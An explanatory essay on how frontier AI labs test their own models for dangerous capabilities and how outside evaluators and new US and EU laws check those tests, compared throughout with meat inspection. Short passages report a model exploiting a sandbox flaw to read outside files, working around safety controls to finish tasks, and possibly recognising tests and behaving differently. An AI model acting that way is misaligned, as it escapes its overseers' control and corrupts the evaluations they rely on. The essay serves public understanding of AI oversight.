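Experts worked through attack scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means the rare insight of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median score was 2, which means the model saves an expert time and fills gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, but a third gave it 0. With so few judges, the result depends a good deal on which experts are chosen.

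In another exercise, teams of biologists and AI specialists had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. The graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of general microbiologists, and seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. This is less reassuring than the experts' ratings, because CB-2 is about replacing scarce expertise. But there were only five teams, and the specialists kept a small advantage because they spotted technical problems the model had missed.

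Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of CB-2. Reviewers had found that it rarely produced new ideas, made overly optimistic plans, sometimes misreported the conclusions of scientific papers, and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. These are sensible reasons, but Anthropic did not say what result would have put the model over the threshold.

The same problem came up with the November upgrade. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of that model's system card, quotes the graders' estimate that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their plans without Mythos 5.2. The figure for another Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, was 8.4 days. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model was below CB-2, but wanted to know what higher number would have changed the decision, and doubted that the method would catch a dangerous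 model in advance.

An inspector in a patty plant can compare a thermometer reading with 155°F. Anthropic has set a comparable number for a different hazard, the automation of its own research. It expects a model able to replace its research staff to score at least 85 per cent on a test built from real engineering problems at the company. A similar figure for CB-2 would be harder to choose because nobody can safely test the real task, but without one an outsider cannot check the decision against the data.

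### Safeguards, and who approved the release

Because Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1, it screens conversations with classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests. It also pays bounties to people who find ways around the classifiers, looks for signs of misuse and protects the model against theft. For its Mythos-class models, it adds limits on biology research that could be used for good or harm, even though it places these models below CB-2.

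A company loses customers if its safeguards block too much. Anthropic launched an earlier model, Fable 5, with almost all biology questions blocked. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August the company cut those blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms, while still barring subjects such as virology and toxicology. A biologist with a harmless question would probably call this an improvement, but the company has a financial interest in a looser filter and also decides how strict the filter should be.

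SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, helped develop some of the biology tests for Mythos 5.1, and the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics graded the RNA designs against the work of 57 people it had tested since 2018. The biology section of the system card does not report an outside judgement on whether the model had reached CB-2. Anthropic writes that input from outside testers contributes to its launch decisions, which leaves the decision with the company.

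Anthropic chose the tests, ran most of them and decided what the results meant, and no outside tester could stop the release. If the tests missed an ability, misuse, a better later test or an outsider's study of the released model might reveal it.

### Testing and release decisions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI divides the work among more people inside the company. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

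In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out Critical ability in cyberattacks. OpenAI says a model can meet that threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or by carrying out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model to qualify. The company released it on 3 September with stronger protections, which its *Safety overview* (2026) describes.

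OpenAI publicly placed its own product in its most dangerous category. This counts in favour of self-testing, because a company trying to hide hazards would not have done so. OpenAI then judged for itself that the new protections were good enough.

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular use. It now requires a review before its staff can use a research model and another before the public can. The earlier review matters because a capable model can do damage inside the company months before anyone outside sees it. A safety case makes validation easier because a reviewer can look for weak steps in the argument instead of inferring the reasoning from scores.

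*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind include outside tests for dangerous capabilities in their pre-release risk assessments.

### The pauses of 2026

Developers also stopped some of their own work in 2026. Axios reported that OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training on 18 August. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

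At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making models behave as intended). He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

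OpenAI's September pause resembles a corrective action in a HACCP plan. But in a meat plant, an inspector can tag the equipment and decide when the company may use it again. No outside tester could have ordered any of these pauses, extended them or set conditions for restarting.

A government intervened once. On 12 June Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a US export-control directive, according to *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a page by the software vendor Bike4Mind. Access had evidently resumed by August, when Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filters. The directive shows that a government can halt use of a finished model, but it gave outside testers no say over how Anthropic trains or tests the next one.

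### How much access outside testers get

What an outsider can find depends on access to the model, information about it and time. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels.

| Level | What testers can do with the model | Information from the company | Where it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Ask questions and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Minimal | A minor update, or a model with low risk |
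| AL2, "grey-box" | Also see some of its internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible words | Substantial | A large rise in ability |
| AL3, "white-box" | Examine its internal workings fully and train it further | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the results |

Deeper access mainly reduces false negatives, in which a test misses a dangerous ability that the model has. Testers who can use only the public version may be measuring its filters rather than its ability. Testers with little time cannot design tests for the particular model or repeat one that went wrong. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators usually got days rather than weeks. The UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an independent testing group, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. The longest evaluations took more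 than 20 working days.

Developers have reasons to limit access. A tester could leak trade secrets, carry knowledge from one company to a rival, or misuse a model version without safeguards, and supervising testers takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these problems with methods other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and rooms where outsiders read documents under supervision. They also recommend that testers keep access to older models so that someone else can repeat the work. Testers cannot recheck a model the company has withdrawn the way engineers in Gujarat could return to the same chimney a few days later.

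The evaluation organisation METR had 10 working days with Mythos 5.1 before its release. It could question the model and read its reasoning, which still counts as black-box access. Anthropic supplied more information than the lowest level would require, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR ran three tests and concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

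The opening summary of Anthropic's *System Card* accurately describes METR's findings as consistent with Anthropic's own assessment. A reader could easily take this to mean that METR had checked the company's decision, but METR wrote that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds.

METR later got much more time. Between 12 August and 29 October it had the equivalent of two or three full-time employees at the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that they still did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

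Anthropic could also remove any non-public information from what METR published. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep rivals from benefiting. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

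METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, though it received free use of the company's models. This avoids the most obvious problem with the auditors in Gujarat and at the Peanut Corporation. But METR needs continued access from companies, which they can refuse. METR says it has carried out trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It also works with the UK institute, belongs to a consortium of the US standards agency NIST and gives technical help to the European AI Office. So several governments and most of the leading companies draw on the same small organisation.

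Testing several companies at once gives a tester some protection, because a company that refuses to take part stands out. For the first Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and see non-public evidence about the risk that AI agents would deliberately cause harm inside a company. Each company could approve which of its secrets METR disclosed, but had no editorial control over the report.

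### What outsiders found that the developer had not reported

The clearest example concerns how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters for safety because a company whose models rapidly improve their successors may have less time to test each one. Anthropic's threshold is met if AI has caused a "dramatic acceleration" in progress, and the company looks for a sustained doubling of the pace that it can attribute to AI.

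Anthropic's public report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. The private version, which METR read, gave a less certain estimate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher but was more likely to be lower. METR calculated from one of Anthropic's own indicators that the pace had risen by a factor of 1.97.

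METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Without access to the private report, METR could not have known how close the company's own estimate was.

The data are consistent with different conclusions. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR roughly guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would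 have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level, just short of the doubling that Anthropic looks for.

Anthropic read the same index differently in September. It argued that Claude Mythos Preview had made a single large jump, and that later models had improved at the old rate from that higher starting point. With only a handful of models, it is hard to tell a jump from a steeper trend. Mythos 5.1 scores 162 on the index, with a plausible range of 158 to 169, and its two predecessors score 159 and 161, both within that range. When Anthropic decided in November that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either, Mowshowitz objected, citing METR's report from a few days before.

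METR had also faulted Anthropic's February report on the same risk for not adequately supporting its conclusion, partly because a staff survey was small and asked questions that people find hard to answer accurately (METR, 2026). This was a check on validation, since METR doubted that the survey could support the conclusion but did not accuse Anthropic of misreporting the survey. In another survey, cited in the system card, Anthropic's technical staff estimated on average that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, while the company put the effect on overall progress below a factor of two. METR suspected that the staff had overestimated.

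Outside testers also sometimes find faults in a model's behaviour. During testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside the sandbox. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity and published an account of it.

### Why a reassuring test can be wrong

Testers can miss a model's ability if they don't bring it out. Mythos 5.1 refuses some dangerous requests, so Anthropic had its biology experts test an earlier version without safeguards instead of the final model. Even that version sometimes refused or underperformed, and Anthropic suspects that this version's scientific weaknesses were somewhat worse than the final model's. Anthropic saw similar weaknesses in the final model, but acknowledged that the difference modestly reduced its confidence.

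The RNA test suggests that results can depend greatly on the resources a model is given. In the standard version, Mythos 5.1 had two hours of computing time and a million tokens, the units of text that it reads and writes. It improved on every measure when Anthropic gave it 24 hours, two million tokens and eight earlier attempts to learn from. A patient attacker could use more time and tokens than either version allowed.

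Tests also become too easy as models improve. Recent Anthropic models have beaten the best human scores on many of the company's automated tests of AI research, so Anthropic did not run those tests on Mythos 5.1. It relied mainly on its employees' experience working with the model. That may be closer to real research than any benchmark, but outsiders cannot repeat it.

A developer that tests its own model also decides whether the test was good enough for the result to count. On a test of running influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of risk for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test used simulated targets and seemed too easy to separate strong models. Both objections are reasonable, but a meat plant could not set aside a *Salmonella* result from FSIS by deciding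 that the test was poor. Developers can also change their tests after a release. OpenAI (2026) noted in the GPT-6 Astra system card on 22 September that it had updated some of its alignment tests, and added the model's results on the new versions.

Companies can also revise the thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel weapons. *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of Anthropic's position in the spring, gives the older wording of the novel-weapons threshold, CB-2. Under that wording, a model reached CB-2 by significantly helping a team, such as a moderately funded group with expert backing, to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The September wording no longer requires damage on that scale, which makes the threshold easier to reach, but it requires the model to replace scarce experts rather than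 just help, which makes it harder. Such a change does not necessarily weaken the threshold, but it makes results from before and after hard to compare.

A companion page, *Section 2*, notes that the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 put less emphasis on pass-or-fail thresholds and more on overall judgements of risk. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). Food plants also choose many of their own critical limits, but they have to keep scientific support for them on file, and a plant could not relax FSIS's *Salmonella* standard just because a competitor's products were more contaminated.

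The last weakness has no close parallel in meat inspection. A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, so a good result may not carry over to ordinary use. Anthropic acknowledges in its August report that this may be more common than it believes. Its monitoring found no case of Mythos 5.1 deliberately underperforming. But the model was among the most capable Anthropic had tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which the company took as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. METR and other testers use that reasoning as part of their evidence.

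The managers at Boar's Head could prepare for a sample because they knew the date, and an unannounced visit would have prevented that. Surprising an AI developer does not help if its model can recognise the test. Developers can partly address this by monitoring what models do in real work. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found that the model worked around safety controls to finish a task in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the outputs checked. Anthropic runs this monitoring itself and decides which results to publish.

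## The laws and agreements that put a checker over AI developers

Anthropic decides which of its monitoring results to publish, but governments now limit how much the largest developers can keep secret. California has required them to publish safety plans since January 2026, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August. Like HACCP, most of the rules in force leave testing to the company and let an official or auditor examine the results. Several proposals in the US Congress would go much further.

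### Europe's AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold. Article 55 requires the developer to test the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

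The Act says little about how to test, so the Commission had independent experts draw up a Code of Practice, which it published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way to show compliance. A developer that signs the safety chapter writes a safety framework, tests its models for four kinds of risk (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation), and gives the Commission's AI Office a report by the time it releases each model. It must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code. Meta refused, though the Act still applies to it.

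The developer therefore chooses and runs most of the tests, but the AI Office does not have to accept the results. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. FSIS similarly ran its own *Salmonella* tests to check on meat plants, but it sampled plants routinely, whereas the AI Office may test only to investigate a systemic risk or when the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance. Article 93 lets the Commission restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

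If the tests miss a hazard, the AI Office depends heavily on the developer to report what went wrong. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared software. OpenAI also has not said whether it told the AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The institute thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, serious property damage or disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer can therefore argue that a near miss does not count, whereas an FSIS inspector can write up a dirty machine before anyone falls ill.

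### California, New York and Illinois

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its heaviest duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Each must publish a framework explaining how it sets thresholds, tests for catastrophic risk, chooses safeguards and uses outside evaluators. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessment with every new frontier model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

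A company that does not follow its own framework breaks the law, and the state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Fines under the EU's AI Act can be much larger, such as $300 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue.

SB 53 is close to HACCP with a records check but no government sampling. The state can penalise a developer for skipping a test it promised in its framework. It cannot reject the framework because the test is too easy, run its own test or block a model's release. In food-safety terms, California can verify that a developer follows its plan but has little power to validate that the plan is good enough. A developer that significantly changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so outsiders can at least see when it changes a threshold.

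The law provides several ways to report a missed hazard. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Members of the public can also report incidents, and the law protects employees who disclose serious risks.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned, described its approach as "trust but verify". In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this approach because AI changes quickly. They argue that rules written too early might lock in bad policy, while waiting could leave people exposed. They therefore see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. They acknowledge that California needs better ways to evaluate models and must make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

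New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same revenue threshold. The state has already opened registration for large developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and they face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The shorter reporting deadline could matter in a cyberattack, which may be over long before California's 15-day deadline. Like California, New York relies on developers to do the testing.

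Illinois went further with SB 315, enacted in July 2026. The law also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year. It is the first state law to require such audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The record of food and pollution auditors suggests that how well the audits work will depend largely on who chooses and pays the auditor.

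A yearly audit also suits a patty plant better than an AI company. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 ten weeks after Mythos 5.1, and at that pace it would release about five models between audits. Most would be on sale before the auditor's next visit, so the auditor would have to judge whether the company's procedures are sound.

### The White House Accord

The federal government has relied on promises so far. When President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The six companies accepted internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).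 Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The White House was considering whether to give the commitments legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

By 31 December, each company is due to hire an auditor, form a safety team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Stan reports that the companies aim to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that agreed these dates with the companies.

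These deadlines do not specify which tests the auditor will run, what access it will have to the models, or whether it must publish its findings, and they do not give it power to delay a release. The arrangement therefore resembles the private audits at the Peanut Corporation of America more than HACCP under FSIS. Kellogg could at least have stopped buying peanut paste from a supplier with a bad audit, while a company that breaks the accord would face embarrassment and perhaps stricter rules later.

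### Federal approval without a statute

The same administration has delayed one model and shut off another. Executive Order 14409 created a voluntary framework for the government to review models before release. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but at the government's request it first released the model to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. The Center for American Progress cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. It argues that this made government approval a formal practice.

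Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 in June, days after launching it. According to an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), the company disputed that the technique worrying officials was dangerous. It said that rival models could do the same and that the government had shown it almost none of the evidence. The article takes no side but points out that the country has no neutral way to settle such a dispute.

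Five Democratic senators complained in August that the reviews were unpredictable and their standards opaque (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). In their letter, they asked which agencies evaluate models, who makes the decisions, and what legal authority the administration would use to restrict a model.

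Legal authority matters because a court can strike down even a published limit backed by the government's own tests, as happened to FSIS in the Supreme Beef case. The AI reviews have the effect of approval before sale, but they have no published limit for a developer to aim for or a court to examine.

### Three bills and an outline from Anthropic's chief executive

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for frontier AI before it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals would not override stronger state laws, and none has passed.

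Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led the original FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that its sponsors introduced it on 23 July and that larger developers had greater duties, which included risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives a threshold of 10^26 operations, the same as California's.

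Two provisions in the July text address weaknesses in other systems. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, developers would have had 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and three of the four definitions of an incident did not require that anyone be harmed. That would have covered many of the near misses that may escape the European rule. The bill would also have required GAO, the agency that criticised FSIS's pilot plants, to report annually on whether the auditors remained independent of the companies they audit.

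Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. The revision relies on independent verification organisations to check models and sets no binding federal safety standards. It resembles HACCP with private verifiers and a government that can step in, but it has no fixed limit like the one for *E. coli* O157 in ground beef.

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by the Targeted News Service. In September, Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, had praised the idea of putting independent monitors inside AI companies and said that the law should require it. His bill goes further in one respect, by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the verification, as in the FRONTIER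 Act. Hashim and colleagues describe this approval requirement as formalising what the Trump administration already does.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to resident meat inspection. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, used them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could also limit how fast a developer's models improve and require meaningful human oversight of their development, which would let it forbid fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed third parties.

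Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and then a discussion draft. Because Maloy is a Republican, the bill is the only one of the three proposals with support from both parties. Jacobs says it would impose civil penalties and give the government emergency authority over models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Beyer says the sponsors are still seeking advice on the text.

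Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, outlines five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on AI that improves itself without human involvement, and control over the pace of progress across the industry. Andrew Stanton's Newsweek article, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026), quotes the details. Under the proposal, government agencies or outside organisations they license would test every frontier model. Evaluators would work inside each company with "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices. The government could block a release or even a training run, but only through a defined process, to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

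Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei's plan would require every frontier company to accept them, because a single careless company could put the public at risk no matter how well the others behaved.

These evaluators could end up much like the inspectors at Boar's Head, who saw the problems but had no rule for when to close the plant. The SAFE draft and Amodei's outline both let the government stop a release because of unacceptable danger. Unless the standards that follow define which test results count as unacceptable, an evaluator could report a problem and the company could still release the model.

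### Who may test, who reads and who may stop a release

The table sets out the position in early December 2026. The last column gives the nearest match in food, or for MONITOR in medicine.

| Arrangement | Who may test the model itself | Who works from the company's documents | Who may stop a release | Nearest match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code (in force) | Developer, outside evaluators, and the AI Office if it has grounds | AI Office | European Commission | HACCP with verification, plus occasional government tests |
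| California SB 53 (in force) | Developer and outsiders it invites | Office of Emergency Services, attorney general and the public | Only the developer | HACCP with a records check |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developer and outsiders it invites | Department of Financial Services and the public | Only the developer | HACCP with a records check |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Developer and outsiders it invites | State officials, and an independent auditor from 2028 | Only the developer | HACCP with a compulsory outside audit |
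| White House Accord (voluntary) | Developer, and the auditor if the company agrees | Auditor and board committee | Only the developer | Private food audit |
| Federal reviews under the executive order (voluntary) | Federal agencies, if the developer takes part | Federal agencies | The administration, on disputed legal grounds | Approval before sale, without a published standard |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (proposed) | Independent verification organisations | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | HACCP with private verifiers |
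| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Independent verification organisations | Commerce Department | Commerce Department, by withholding approval | Approval of a new medicine |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | The same evaluators | Commerce Secretary | Resident meat inspectors |
| Amodei's outline (essay) | Agencies or testers they license | Embedded evaluators and regulators | Government, including for training | Resident inspectors, plus outside tests |

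The arrangements differ most in who can keep a model off the market. In the three states and under the accord, a developer that has published its plan and reported its results truthfully can release a model even if it alarms every outside reader. The European Commission can order such a model off the market, but developers do not need its approval before release.

### The charge of regulatory capture

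David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). In this kind of capture, a leading company helps write rules that suit it and burden its rivals, before there are any inspectors to influence. Amodei acknowledged in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that Anthropic had faced this accusation before because it supported regulation. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his latest proposals got a cold reception outside the company.

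Some people who want more regulation also distrust Amodei. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. A rule that slowed every company equally could preserve Anthropic's lead. Karpf also notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably to the September essay. Their support does not answer the charge of self-interest, because they also run large AI companies.

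The state laws reserve their main duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so a start-up would escape most of the cost of compliance. A newcomer that grows past the threshold would take on those duties, but a company of that size can afford a compliance department. FSIS similarly eased the burden on small meat plants by giving them longer to adopt HACCP.

The best evidence for the charge is a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October, which points to rules that are too weak. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the draft would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping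 its developer's control. Developers could have paid their own evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. The bill would also have overridden some state laws.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The requirement that a risk be imminent supports his argument. A model that could help someone build a weapon next year might not qualify, even though it would need to be stopped before release. The ban on fees that depend on results is also a weak protection, because an evaluator would still want the company's repeat business, as the auditors in Gujarat did.

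Anthropic's spokesperson said the draft reflected policies the company had advocated since June. Amodei's outline, which came six weeks after Politico published the draft, was tougher. It would let the government block training as well as releases, and it would leave states free to go further in most areas. The change may be sincere or a response to criticism, but an essay commits a company to less than the text of a bill it lobbies for. Congress can use Anthropic's ideas without letting the company set the terms on which the government may intervene.

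### Whether the government could judge a test

Another objection is that agencies lack the staff and knowledge to check frontier models, and the proposals give this some support. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that a framework OpenAI published in June gave far more detail on overriding state laws than on the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors the system would depend on. Policymakers would have to develop much of that themselves.

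The July version of the FRONTIER Act had a similar gap. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill would have given great power to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department but said little about the office supporting that person. The Commerce Secretary would have appointed the under secretary without the Senate confirmation that the department's other under secretaries need. The bill did not mention CAISI, the government's existing centre for AI testing.

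Supporters of outside checks have three replies. The government can license private testers, as the FRONTIER and MONITOR bills propose. It can appoint independent experts for a particular case, as the AI Office can. Or it can hire its own evaluators and put them inside the companies, as the SAFE draft would, so that they learn from daily work with the models. All three approaches draw on the same small group of specialists. *Trust but Verify* had 13 authors, one of whom has since joined Anthropic and another the California office that receives incident reports. One of the report's advisers now works at OpenAI.

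Hiring more people would solve only part of the problem. FSIS had an established laboratory test for *Salmonella*, but AI evaluators have no agreed test score that marks a threshold such as Anthropic's CB-2. A government evaluator would be free of the company's commercial interest but would still lack that score. The objection is therefore a strong argument for paying for better tests, but because companies lack good tests too, it is a weaker argument for leaving the judgement to them.

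### Fifty sets of rules, China and the president's veto

Supporters of a single national standard warn of a "fifty-state patchwork", as Representative Scott Peters called it when he backed the July version of the FRONTIER Act in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. So far, the three state laws overlap heavily, and a developer that reported within 72 hours and underwent an annual audit would satisfy much of what they require. The objection would become more serious if states began to demand conflicting tests of the same model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that a federal law on frontier safety should mainly set a minimum, and would accept national rules that override the states on subjects such as deepfakes and content labels.

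Critics also fear that a slower American industry would let China catch up. In response, Amodei would combine domestic regulation with export controls on chips, blocks on China's remote use of data centres and better protection of model weights, the files that contain a trained model. That is a reasonable answer, though it depends on the controls working. The objection is weaker against incident reports and outside tests, which take some staff time but need not delay a model for long.

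The proposals also face a political obstacle. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek he expects the administration to veto any AI regulation. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought Republicans might cooperate after seeing the consequences of doing nothing. Even if the president signed the SAFE AI Act in mid-2027, most of its measures would not start until 18 months later, around the beginning of 2029, but the Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would begin almost at once.

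## What checking by sample can and cannot show about an AI test

Whichever of these rules applies, the easiest way for an outsider to check a developer's test results is to redo a random sample of them, much as FSIS tests a sample of a plant's chicken. This can show whether the developer ran the test properly, but not whether the test could have revealed a dangerous ability.

### Rechecking 60 results

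Suppose a developer reports several thousand scored answers from a dangerous-capability evaluation, and 5 per cent of the scores are wrong. An auditor picks 60 answers at random and rescores them. The chance of finding at least one wrong score is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 per cent.

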